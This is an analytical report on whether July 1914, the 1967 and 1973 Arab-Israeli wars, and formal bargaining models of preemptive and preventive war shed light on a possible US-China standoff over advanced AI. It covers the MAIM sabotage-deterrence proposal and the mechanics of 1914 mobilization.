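# What the crises of 1914, 1967 and 1973 can and cannot teach about a standoff over AI

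## The comparison and its terms

The United States and China are spending heavily on artificial intelligence (AI), and some strategists worry that one might attack the other's AI programme to stop it from pulling far ahead. The terms they use (preemption, first strikes, escalation) come from older crises, in which armies were on the move and a government had to decide whether to strike first or wait. The most famous is July 1914, when an assassination led to the First World War in about five weeks. If two powers fear each other's AI programmes, are they in the same position as the armies of July 1914?

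Leaders who think they are in a crisis like that of 1914 will think that days matter and that the side that hesitates will lose. If they think they face a long industrial rivalry instead, they have time to check their beliefs about the other side and to talk to it.

### Three crises

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and a month later Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. Russia, which backed Serbia, ordered its whole army to mobilize on 30 July. Germany, whose war plan required it to beat France before Russia was ready, mobilized and declared war on Russia on 1 August. By 4 August France, Belgium and Britain were in the war too.

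In May 1967 Egypt moved its army into the Sinai peninsula, told the United Nations peacekeepers there to leave and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Israel called up its reserves, and on 5 June its aircraft destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground.

Six years later, on the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel's leaders had warning that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. Prime Minister Golda Meir turned down a proposal to strike first from the air, largely because she feared losing American support, and the attack came that afternoon.

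In all three cases, mobilization means calling up reserves and moving an army to its war stations, on a given day's order and to a timetable. In 1914 this was a railway timetable. In *War by train timetable*, the Substack writer paulham describes the result as a race across Europe to deliver the most men and arms to the front, and compares the decision to send the first train with pressing the nuclear button. Stopping the trains was technically possible but hard, because one side's departures would set off the other's. The historian A. J. P. Taylor went further and claimed that the timetables imposed the war on Europe's statesmen, but other historians dispute this.

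### The AI terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Superintelligence is AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that the gap between superintelligence and humans might be as wide as the one between humans and frogs. Part of the fear about AI is how quickly AGI could lead to superintelligence. AI systems that do AI research might produce better AI systems, which would do the research even faster, and so on. The literature calls this an intelligence explosion.

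These definitions are less precise than they look. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania, lets each contributor define AGI. One contributor, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller, counts a system as AGI only if it can also improve itself autonomously. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr uses "superintelligence" loosely, for AI that performs thousands of functions as well as humans or, in some cases, dramatically better. Rendall and his co-authors might call such a system AGI. A general staff in 1914 knew what a mobilization order was, but two governments that define AGI differently could also disagree about whether a rival has it or is a month away from it.

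The remaining terms describe how developers make these systems. Compute means the chips and computing time used to train and run AI models. A training run is the computation, lasting weeks or months, that produces or improves a model. It takes place in data centres, which are large buildings full of chips. The result is a file of learned numbers, called model weights, that constitutes the trained model. Anyone who holds the file can copy it, so an attacker who destroys the data centre where a company trained a model does not destroy the model if a copy exists elsewhere. Reconstitution is the company's work of rebuilding the capability it lost in the attack.

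### Preemption and prevention

This comparison must distinguish "preemptive" from "preventive" attacks, though people often use the words as synonyms. *Striking First*, a 2006 RAND study by Mueller and four co-authors, distinguishes them by the attacker's motive. A preemptive attacker believes that the enemy is about to attack and that there is an advantage in striking first. A preventive attacker believes that its rival is growing stronger and that fighting later would be worse than fighting now.

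Israel's air strike of June 1967 is the standard example of preemption. Whatever Egypt intended, Israeli leaders expected war within days and thought that whichever side destroyed the other's aircraft on the ground would win. Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor near Baghdad in June 1981 is an example of prevention. Iraq had no nuclear weapon, but Israel acted because the reactor might allow Iraq to build one years later.

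If a side learned for certain that its enemy would not attack this year, it would lose its reason for preemption but not for prevention, which is a response to an expected shift in power. Preemption depends on a first-strike advantage, the difference between a side's chance of winning if it attacks first and its chance if the enemy does. Prevention depends on a power shift, an expected change over time in the two sides' chances of winning a war. Strategists use the term "crisis stability" for a situation in which neither side gains by striking first, even when it fears war. The temptation to prevention can remain strong in such a crisis.

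A government that sabotaged a rival's AI training run would normally be engaged in prevention, because training a model is not an attack on anyone. Mueller reaches the same view and calls preventive attack the path to conflict that matters most for the AGI race. He widens the term to include cyberattacks and sabotage as well as open war, even when the aim is only to weaken a rival before a possible conflict.

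One case falls between prevention and preemption. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that leaders who believed a rival was close to neutralizing their nuclear deterrent might feel an "imperative to strike first". Losing a deterrent is a power shift, as in the ordinary preventive case. But if it could happen within weeks, and the leaders expected the rival to exploit it at once, their reasoning would look much more like preemption. This version of the AI scenario most resembles July 1914, and it depends on beliefs about speed and intent that the ordinary preventive case does not require.

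Other authors distinguish preemption from prevention differently or not at all. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes strikes made before superintelligence exists as preemptive, although they are preventive by Mueller's definition. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a work of game theory, preemption appears to mean deploying an AGI system before the competitor does, with no attack involved. A reader of these works could easily think that the logic of 1967 applies to all of them. The rest of this report uses both words in their narrow senses.

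### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

An AI standoff is a confrontation in which one state threatens to disrupt or attack another's development of advanced AI. The best-known proposal for managing one is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which rivals deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, proposed it in March 2025.

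Their reasoning starts with a state that is behind a rival making an all-out bid for superintelligence. If the rival succeeds and keeps control of the system, it may acquire weapons and defences that no one can match, and the state that is behind would survive only as long as the rival allowed it. If the rival loses control, that state may perish along with everyone else. Both outcomes are terrible for a state that does nothing, so it has no good reason to wait and sabotages the project before it is finished. Since every capable state can work this out, each should expect sabotage if it makes such a bid, and that expectation should deter it from trying.

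Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arranged the possible responses as an escalation ladder. It rises from espionage through covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. They thought physical strikes would probably be unnecessary.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also argues that AI projects are easy enough to sabotage that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the situation of the AI powers, whether or not any government has announced it. On this view, MAIM is the default condition, and policy can only make it more or less stable. Several strategists deny this.

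The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. In both cases, fear of what the other side will do restrains each side. But mutual assured destruction relied on the threat of retaliation after an attack, and it did not require either superpower to bomb the other's laboratories. Under MAIM, a state threatens to attack a rival that has done nothing except build, which in the terms above is a standing threat of prevention.

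*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* puts the nuclear half of this contrast into a formula. Let *V* be what a state would gain from a successful nuclear first strike, π the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can reply, *D* the damage if it does not, and *I* a cost that the attacker bears either way. The attacker breaks even when

π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* = 0,

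so striking pays only if the prize is larger than

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

If *I* is 10, *D* is 100 and the strike has an even chance of disarming the enemy, the prize has to exceed 120. If the enemy has hidden its missiles well and the chance falls to one in ten, the prize has to exceed 1,000. A more destructive war also raises the threshold. If *D* is 200 and the odds are even, the prize has to exceed 220. This is how deterrence works, since the reason to wait grows stronger as retaliation becomes more destructive and more certain.

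Both effects disappear in the paper's model of the AGI race. No one can threaten a second strike, and waiting does not lower the chance of a global catastrophe, because the other player may go ahead anyway. The threshold for deploying does not depend on the damage *D*, so even an enormous expected disaster deters neither player. MAIM can be read as an attempt to restore the missing threat by giving a player who waits some means of stopping one who does not. Whether sabotage could do this depends on how much a rival can see and how much damage an attack would do, and the formula includes neither factor.

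### Who compares AI with 1914

Explicit comparisons with the mobilizations of 1914 seem to be rare, and comparisons with 1967 or 1973 are even harder to find. The clearest is a personal essay by the Substack writer robertsdavidn, who is trying to understand how AI could doom humanity and is reminded of how the First World War began. He writes that the war planners of France, Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia had more than forty years without a major European war to prepare for the next one. They all concluded that whoever gathered a vast army fastest would win, and that only railways running to an hour-by-hour plan could do this. The essay vividly describes how separate preparations that each look sensible can together create a trap. It is thin evidence about whether one government would attack another's data centres, and it starts from a different worry.

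Established strategists mostly compare the standoff over AI to the Cold War. Ferguson made his name partly with a book on the First World War, yet in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (2026) he likens the contest between the United States and China to the nuclear arms race and wishes for a new Henry Kissinger to supply the doctrine. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also draw on what steadied the nuclear rivalry. They recommend that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack and build defences against an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race.

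Rendall and colleagues choose the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as their comparison. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and that a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI systems were in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Mazarr looks at preventive wars in general, which great powers have sometimes launched when they feared being subjugated.

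Few people make the comparison by name, but it is worth testing because others use the same reasoning without naming it. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a disarming first strike, even an unjustified fear, could make states quick to attack in a crisis, which is close to what people mean when they invoke July 1914. They also cite Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) on states that turn to preventive war, and Copeland explains 1914 as Germany's choice to fight before Russia grew too strong. These are two different explanations of 1914, one based on railway mobilization and the other on fear of decline, and an AI standoff might fit one but not the other.

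### Four proposed differences

Four features of AI could undermine the comparison with all three crises. Companies build up AI continuously over years, largely for commercial reasons, whereas an army mobilizes on an order and finishes in days or weeks. AI also "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", as Rendall and colleagues put it, while reservists and troop trains are hard to hide. Israel's first strike in 1967 made the battle that followed easier to win, but an attack on a training run would delay development, with no battle to follow. A first strike in the older crises would have hit armed forces, whereas Mueller's targets for an attack on AI include laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies and researchers, most of them civilian.

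## Theory: when striking first pays

Simple game theory can quantify two of those differences: the pace of the AI buildup and the absence of a battle that striking first would make easier to win. The models of war below describe when two governments fight even though both would lose something by it.

### Fear of the other side's fear

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) opens a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and finds an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may suspect that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks he is about to, and he may fire first to be safe. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the RAND paper that became the chapter, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could reason their way into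 war like this, with a small initial chance of attack growing as each took account of the other's fear.

Fear of a first strike is dangerous when striking first matters a lot to the outcome, as a made-up example shows. Two equal states share a prize worth 1, half each. War would leave each worse off by 0.2, and whichever attacks first has a 65 per cent chance of winning everything. A state that attacks can expect 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45, which is less than the 0.5 it has in peace. A state that waits and is attacked can expect only 0.35 − 0.2 = 0.15. If *r* is the chance that the other side is about to attack, waiting is worth 0.5 − 0.35*r*, so attacking becomes the better choice once *r* passes one in seven. If the first attacker's chance of winning were only 52 per cent, *r* would have to pass 82 per cent.

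One government's fear of attack does not always increase the other's, however. If both put the chance of attack at 5 per cent, and each knows that the other has made the same estimate, each can work out that the other will wait. The political scientist Robert Powell argued in 1989 that rational adversaries would not fall into Schelling's spiral. The spiral seems to require something more, such as doubt about how much the other government minds war, or a warning system that sometimes gives false alarms.

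In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling put much of the blame on military forces that reward haste, citing the railway mobilizations of 1914 as an illustration. His remedy was forces that can survive an attack, which he had recommended in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) as protection against "accidental", "preemptive" and "false alarm" attacks. A government with such forces has time to find out whether a suspected attack is real. Frelinger and Mueller's advice to make the American AI industry resilient applies much the same idea to data centres.

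### The bargain that a first strike can destroy

Two sides can fail to agree on a settlement that would leave both better off, even when both know that war is wasteful. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon uses the example of two gunslingers to explain why this happens in cases of preemption. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather leave the other alone than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings often teach people to cooperate, but they can't do so here because the first betrayal would kill one of the two.

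Fearon turns this into a condition on states. A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and *x* is the share that A receives in peace. If A attacks first, it wins the whole prize with probability *pf*. If B attacks first, A wins with the lower probability *ps*. War costs the two states *cA* and *cB*, in the same units as the prize. A can expect *pf* − *cA* from attacking, so it keeps the peace only if

*x* ≥ *pf* − *cA*.

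B wins with probability 1 − *ps* when it attacks. It therefore needs a share 1 − *x* of at least 1 − *ps* − *cB*, which is the same as

*x* ≤ *ps* + *cB*.

Some value of *x* satisfies both conditions only if the lower limit is no higher than the upper one. When

*pf* − *ps* > *cA* + *cB*,

every possible division leaves at least one side wanting to attack. The left-hand side is the first-strike advantage, and the right-hand side is the total cost of the war.

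Suppose A wins with probability 0.7 if it attacks first and 0.4 if B does, and fighting destroys 0.1 of the prize's value for each side. A will not accept less than 0.6 of the prize, and B will not let A have more than 0.5, so no division removes both sides' incentive to attack first. Because war destroys 0.2 of the value in total, there are still settlements that both would prefer to war, but neither side can trust the other to keep to one.

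Now suppose the attack hits data centres and leaves both armies intact, so that A's chance of winning any war that follows is 0.52 if it attacks first and 0.48 if it does not. A will accept anything above 0.42 and B will concede anything up to 0.58, which leaves plenty of room to settle. The advantage of attacking first would have to grow from 0.04 to more than 0.2 before no settlement was possible. That might happen if armies came to depend in combat on AI models running in those data centres.

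Fearon distinguishes a first strike that improves the attacker's odds of winning from one that only reduces the attacker's losses. Smaller losses narrow the range of bargains both sides would accept, but they don't create the gunslingers' problem. Covert sabotage of a training run probably carries small losses for the attacker. A government might be tempted to try it for other reasons, but the small losses alone give neither side a reason to fear waiting another day.

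Fearon doubts that even July 1914 fits the extreme case. European leaders apparently believed that striking first gave a very large advantage, but they had lived at peace with the same military technology until that summer. He thinks first-strike advantages more often make other quarrels harder to settle. In 1914 the range of possible bargains was narrow, so relatively few costly signals of resolve were enough to commit both sides to war.

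### When the rival is growing stronger

To model prevention, we need more than one period. Let A be the rising state and B the declining one. Each of two periods has a prize worth 1, and A's chance of winning a war is *p1* in the first period and *p2* in the second. A war in the first period settles who gets both prizes. As before, war costs A *cA* and B *cB*.

If B fights at once, it can expect 2(1 − *p1*) − *cB*. If it waits, the best it can hope for is the whole of the first prize and some of the second. By then A could fight and expect *p2* − *cA*, so no promise by A to accept less than that is believable. B can therefore count on at most 1 − *p2* + *cA* in the second period. It fights if

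2(1 − *p1*) − *cB* > 1 + 1 − *p2* + *cA*,

which simplifies to

*p2* − 2*p1* > *cA* + *cB*.

*p1* is multiplied by 2 because a war now is fought over both prizes. A state that waits can at least collect the first prize in full.

Suppose again that the war costs each side 0.1. If A's chance of winning will rise from 0.2 to 0.9, then *p2* − 2*p1* is 0.5, which is above the total cost of 0.2. B gets 1.5 from fighting now and at most 1.2 from waiting, so it fights. If A's chance will rise only to 0.5, the difference is 0.1, which is below the total cost. B still gets 1.5 from fighting but could get as much as 1.6 from waiting, so the two can find a bargain.

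That second result assumes that A, the rising state, does not dictate terms in the second period. If it did, it would leave B only the 0.4 that B could get by fighting. Waiting would then be worth at most 1.4 to B, and B would fight even over the smaller shift. So the condition marks the point at which no believable bargain exists, but the two sides can still fail to reach one below that point.

In Fearon's version of this model, which has infinitely many periods, a declining state may fight even if it doesn't expect its rival ever to attack. It fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once the rival is stronger. A government worried about a rival's superintelligence could reason the same way, even if it were sure the rival would never attack.

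In Fearon's model, a rising state may want to give up some of its future strength, because a smaller advantage tomorrow may save it from an attack today. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why rising states don't always do this, since states do sometimes create demilitarized zones to make an attack harder. In his model, shifts in power never cause war as long as the two sides can negotiate over the sources of power. In practice, those negotiations can be too burdensome, or domestic politics can block them. For AI, the equivalent might be a limit on compute or a promise of shared access, and the other side would have to be able to check that it was being kept.

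### Fast and slow shifts

Powell (2006) found that preemption and prevention share a mechanism. In a model with many periods, let *MA*(*t*) and *MB*(*t*) be what A and B could each secure by fighting at time *t*, *T* the total value of everything still to come, and δ the weight that both give to the next period compared with this one. Peace breaks down if

δ*MA*(*t* + 1) − *MA*(*t*) > *T* − [*MA*(*t*) + *MB*(*t*)].

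The left-hand side is the growth in what the rising state could take by force. The right-hand side is the saving from not fighting, meaning what is left over after each side receives what it would get by fighting. If the growth in a single period exceeds that saving, the rising state cannot believably offer enough to keep the peace. With two periods and equal weight on both, this is the condition derived above.

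Preemption fits because a state that decides not to strike gives its rival the chance to strike first. By waiting, it in effect accepts a sudden loss of power, because its chance of winning may fall even though its army is as strong as before.

Extending the example to ten years shows what difference speed makes. The prize is worth 1 each year, and a war reduces each side's total payoff by 1. A's chance of winning starts at 0.2 and eventually rises to 0.9.

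If the whole rise comes in the second year, B can expect 10 × 0.8 − 1 = 7 from fighting at once. If B waits, it gets at most 1 in the first year. A could then expect 9 × 0.9 − 1 = 7.1 of the remaining 9 from fighting, which leaves B at most 1.9. Waiting therefore brings B at most 2.9 in total, so B fights at once.

If A's rise is spread evenly over the ten years, its threat is strongest in the fifth year. Its chance of winning is then about 0.51, and it could expect roughly 2.1 from fighting over the six years that remain. B could therefore receive at most about 7.9 from a peaceful settlement, which is more than the 7 from fighting. A's final strength is the same in both cases, but the slow rise gives it years to compensate B.

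A gradual AI buildup is safer in this respect than its eventual size suggests, because each year's growth in chips and data centres changes the balance only a little and the two governments can adjust their terms as they go. This helps less if a government cares only about its position in twenty years, since compensation along the way is worth little to it.

An intelligence explosion would produce the dangerous version, even after a long calm. Suppose A's chance of winning stays at 0.2 for six years and jumps to 0.9 in the seventh. In the sixth year, with five prizes left, B gets 5 × 0.8 − 1 = 3 from fighting and at most 2.4 from waiting. These calculations depend on the shift that leaders expect, so a government that wrongly believes its rival is about to automate AI research has the same reason to attack as one that is right.

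How much a war would destroy matters as much as speed. In one of Powell's models, fighting destroys a fraction *d* of everything at stake, and governments value the future almost as much as the present. A single jump in A's chance of winning then leads B to fight only if it exceeds *d*/(1 − *d*). If war destroys a fifth of the value, a jump of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If war destroys half, the jump would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible. A full nuclear war would surely destroy at least half of what the United States and China were fighting over. A preventive attack makes sense for such states only if they expect it to stay limited, so the case for attacking data centres depends heavily on how likely the attack is to escalate.

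Powell also describes how a slow rivalry can end in war. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. In that case, he thought, the country would have to consider starting the war at the most favourable moment. This reasoning applies even without a sudden jump in power, as long as keeping up with the rival year after year costs more than trying to eliminate it.

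### Attacking on a mistaken reading

We have so far assumed that each government knows how strong the other is and will be. In reality, governments have reasons to hide their strength. Fearon gives the example of 1904, when Russian leaders thought their army could almost certainly beat Japan's, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan knew more about both armies, but Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan would have made its plan less likely to work by explaining it. A country with an unusually good unreleased AI model could be in a similar position.

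*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) studies power shifts that a state brings about by investing in weapons. If a rival can see the investment perfectly, there is peace, because the state knows that investing would provoke an attack and so does not invest. Supporters of MAIM hope for something similar. If the rival cannot see clearly, the state may be tempted to build in secret and reveal the weapons only once they are finished. Knowing this, the rival may attack on ambiguous evidence, and sometimes it will attack a state that was building nothing. The paper's example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

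The two-period example shows how such a mistake can be a reasonable bet. If the jump from 0.2 to 0.9 is really coming, B gains 0.3 by fighting now. If A's chance will stay at 0.2, B could have had up to 1.7 in peace, and it loses 0.2 by fighting. It breaks even when its belief that the jump is coming equals

(*cA* + *cB*) / (*p2* − 2*p1*),

which here is 0.2 / 0.5, or 40 per cent.

Suppose the rival is making a bid for dominance in 20 of 100 such situations. Intelligence raises the alarm in 18 of those 20, and also in 16 of the other 80. After an alarm, the chance that the bid is real is therefore 18 in 34, or 53 per cent. This is above the 40 per cent threshold, so B attacks after every alarm, and 47 per cent of its attacks are mistakes.

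The less damage a war would do to each side, the less certain B has to be before attacking. If the damage is 0.05 instead of 0.1, B needs to be only 20 per cent sure. Debs and Monteiro reach a similar result in their model: the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to be waged against states that are not arming. This is awkward for MAIM, which relies on sabotage being easy, because the easier sabotage is, the less certain a government has to be before ordering it.

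Evidence also changes over time. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, models a rival's weapons programme that advances step by step while another state watches it through imperfect intelligence. The watching state acts on its estimate of the rival's progress, so it may attack a programme that is years from success or leave alone one that is almost finished. An AI programme would be even harder to judge from abroad if its own managers didn't know what their next model would be able to do.

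### When an attack only buys time

In these models, a war settles everything that follows, but an attack on a data centre would not. If the company can rebuild, the attack would only delay the shift in power.

Suppose the shift will cut B's share of each year's prize from 0.8 to 0.1, so that every year of delay is worth 0.7 to B. Let the attack cost B 0.3, including whatever the rival does in return. The attack is then worth 0.7 times the delay in years, minus 0.3:

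| Time the rival needs to rebuild | Value of one attack to B |
|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.10 |
| 12 months | 0.40 |
| 6 months | 0.05 |
| 3 months | −0.13 |

B breaks even if an attack delays the rival by about five months. Repeating attacks that gain less time than that still leaves B worse off. If the rival takes a year to rebuild, B can hold off the shift by attacking once a year, losing 0.3 to save 0.7. If the rival takes three months, B has to attack four times a year, losing 1.2 to save the same 0.7. The rival will probably also learn from each attack, spread out its computers and keep more copies of its model weights, so the delays should get shorter.

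A slower shift also weakens the case for attacking, because B loses less in each year that it fails to delay the shift. In *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012), Bas and Coe found that a state that already has a new military technology is more likely to fight to keep a rival from getting it when the resulting shift in power would be large, likely and lasting.

A short delay could be worth more to B than the table shows if B is in the race itself. If A is six months ahead and the first to finish takes nearly everything, delaying A by slightly more than six months could be worth almost the whole prize, because it would put B in front. But once A has fallen behind, it has the same reason to attack B's data centres, and it may be able to do so before B finishes. The case for sabotage as a way of winning therefore depends on B being able to protect its programme better than A did.

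### A race to deploy

*The Suicide Region*, a December 2025 paper by the finance scholar David Tan, models when a state will deploy AGI. The claim that the winner takes nearly everything is central to the model, in which neither state can attack the other's programme. Tan later revised the paper as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

Two identical states compete to deploy first. The value of AGI, *V*, drifts up and down at random, rather like a share price. Deploying costs *I*. The system turns out to be safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is unsafe, both states suffer a catastrophe of size *D*. If it is safe, the second state gets a share *S* of the value and the first gets the rest. The leader's payoff is

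(1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*,

and the follower's is

*S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

The catastrophe appears in both, so it drops out when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* is larger than

*I* / [(1 − 2*S*)π].

A state that thought only about whether deploying was worthwhile in itself would wait for a higher value,

[*I* + (1 − π)*D*] / [(1 − *S*)π].

Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the suicide region. There, a state deploys even though it expects to lose, because it expects to lose more if the other state deploys first.

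If the second state gets nothing and the numbers are those of the earlier nuclear example (*I* = 10, *D* = 100 and even odds), the race threshold is 20 and the cautious threshold is 120, which is also the threshold for a nuclear first strike. Doubling *D*, the size of the catastrophe, raises only the cautious threshold, which does not determine when states deploy in Tan's race.

The race gets worse if each state thinks it is more careful than its rival. With the same numbers, a state that thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of deploying safely, and its rival a 40 per cent chance, will deploy first no matter how little the system is worth. Fear of disaster then gives it a reason to hurry. Tan concludes that "warning shots", meaning accidents short of a global catastrophe, would not slow the race unless they led governments to change the payoffs.

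The result holds even if the second state gets a modest share of the value, though it would fail if a state that finished second could copy the winner's methods and catch up quickly. If the second state gets a quarter of the value, the race threshold only doubles, from 20 to 40, while the cautious one rises to 160. The suicide region closes when the second state's share reaches about 45 per cent. The cancellation of *D* depends on a separate assumption, that the two states face the same catastrophe with the same probability whichever of them deploys.

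Tan does not test either assumption against evidence. He supports the winner-takes-all premise by citing writers who expect the first AGI to dominate every domain. He acknowledges that the model has only two players and assumes safety research proceeds at a fixed rate in both countries, and that real states might suffer unequally from a disaster.

In Tan's model, monitoring can make the race safer or more dangerous. If reliable monitoring shows that a rival is years away from AGI, the leader has time to slow down and work on safety. But if it shows that the rival is about to deploy, the state that is behind may rush out an unsafe system of its own. Tan would therefore combine monitoring with an agreement to share the prize. The model does not let players choose sabotage, which is the obvious move at that point under MAIM.

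### What models can and cannot establish

A government may be right that AI will transform the balance of power and still be wrong to conclude that it must attack soon. It would also need to believe that the change will be sudden, that an attack will delay it for long enough, and that the damage from the war will stay small. Formal models can show that the conclusion depends on these separate claims, each of which can be checked.

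The models take a country's chance of winning a war as an input, and nobody knows how far a given AI system would change it. In the two-period example, peace was possible if that chance rose from 0.2 to 0.5, but war was certain if it rose to 0.9. Most of the models also treat a state as a single person, but Powell shows that a faction in power may prefer a wasteful war to a good settlement if fighting improves its chance of staying in office.

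Another weakness concerns how wars end. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that explanations based on broken promises do not meet the historian Geoffrey Blainey's requirement that a theory of war also account for peace. If two states fight because neither can trust the other's promises, the theory must explain how fighting makes those promises believable. Older models avoid the problem by assuming that the winner takes everything for good. That assumption fits especially badly with an attack that destroys some buildings but leaves the engineers, the money and the rivalry in place.

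Writers who apply this theory to AI disagree about the risk of war. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses Fearon's two explanations, private information and broken promises, to argue that there is a significant risk of what it calls pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also draw on the literature on preventive war, but judge the probability of war low in absolute terms. They think a state that already had AGI would be more likely to fight to keep its monopoly than a state without AGI would be to fight to prevent that monopoly. Fearon's equations are compatible with either forecast, because they take the size of the power shift and the cost of war as given.

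## 1914: what mobilization did and what historians dispute

In late July 1914, Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, warned his government that once Germany had begun preparing, France would give up ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, takes the figure from Joffre's memoirs and dates the warning to 29 July, though other historians date it to 31 July. Joffre was pressing the cabinet to order the call-up, so the figure is better evidence of what he wanted ministers to believe than of how much territory a day's delay would actually have lost.

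### From the ultimatum to war

On 23 July Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum over the assassination. Russia's ministers met on 24 and 25 July, decided to stand by Serbia even if that meant war, and ordered preparations that would let the army mobilize faster. France began its own preliminary measures on 25 July.

On 28 July Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, and Russia announced that it would call up part of its army the next day, against Austria-Hungary alone. The Russian generals only then told the ministers that they had no plan for a partial mobilization. Improvising one would disrupt the railway timetables and leave the frontier with Germany open. General Yanushkevich, the chief of staff, told Sergei Sazonov, the foreign minister, that general mobilization "could not be put into operation" once a partial one had begun. The government had to choose between general mobilization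 and backing down. It ordered general mobilization at six in the evening on 30 July.

Germany could not easily wait while Russia prepared, because each day of Russian preparation shortened the time Germany had to beat France under its war plan, the Schlieffen Plan. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, warned the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, that the military situation was becoming "from day to day more unfavorable". On 29 July the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, told the Russians that if they mobilized against Austria-Hungary, Germany would have to mobilize too.

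On 30 July 1914, German leaders sent Austria-Hungary conflicting messages. In *New Light on 1914?* (2017), a forum with Jervis and colleagues, the historian Marc Trachtenberg describes how Chancellor Bethmann changed course when he learned of Russia's partial mobilization. At three in the morning, Bethmann demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated settlement. Later that day Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, urged the Austrians to mobilize because "every hour of delay makes the situation worse".

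Reliable news of Russia's general mobilization reached Berlin at 11.45 on the morning of 31 July. Germany ordered preliminary measures at one o'clock and sent ultimatums to Russia and France. On 1 August it ordered full mobilization, declared war on Russia and sent troops into Luxembourg.

The German army was in a hurry partly because of Liège, a Belgian fortress city that controlled a railway junction on the route to France. Moltke had written before the war that the advance through Belgium would hardly be possible without it. The Germans needed its tunnels and bridges intact, so they had to arrive before the Belgians fortified the ground between the forts. Units of the standing army were therefore to attack as soon as Germany mobilized, long before the reservists reached their stations. The general staff kept this plan secret even from Bethmann, who was conducting the diplomacy. The city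 held out longer than the planners had hoped but fell in time for the advance into France.

### What made mobilization dangerous

Because each mobilization had a fixed first day, the staffs could count who was ahead and by how much. Neither side could keep the order secret for long, but each could hope to keep it secret for a while. Van Evera collected the times:

| Measure | Ordered | First reports in Berlin | Firm conclusion in Berlin |
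|---|---|---|---|
| Russian preliminary measures | 4 p.m. on 25 July to 3.26 a.m. on 26 July | Early on 26 July | 4 p.m. on 27 July |
| Russian general mobilization | 6 p.m. on 30 July | Very late on 30 July | 11.45 a.m. on 31 July |

Germany seems to have discovered France's preliminary measures about two days late. Van Evera adds the time that governments took to respond and estimates that a state could gain at most two to four days by mobilizing first.

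Some leaders expected to hide more than they could. Sazonov apparently did not realize that the Russian army would post its call-up notices in the streets. According to a second-hand account, the German ambassador stunned officials at the Russian foreign ministry by walking in carrying one of the red notices. Sazonov also feared that Germany could call up many of its reservists quietly, by personal letter. If he had believed that Russia would notice a German call-up at once, he would have had less reason to hurry.

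A lead of a few days in mobilizing looked valuable because armies multiplied their strength in about two weeks by calling up reservists, but not everyone thought it decisive. Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, seemed content at one point for Germany to mobilize two or three days after Russia, because Germany would still finish first. At other times he too pressed for haste.

Limiting mobilization was difficult for both Germany and Russia. When the Kaiser asked Moltke to send the whole army east against Russia and leave France alone, Moltke replied that this was impossible and would produce a "disorganized mob of armed men". But Van Evera suspects that the generals exaggerated. The Russian staff thought a partial mobilization unwise, which gave it a reason not to plan for one and to tell ministers that it was impossible. To that extent, soldiers had chosen the rigidity of 1914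 in peacetime, and civilians had not checked that choice.

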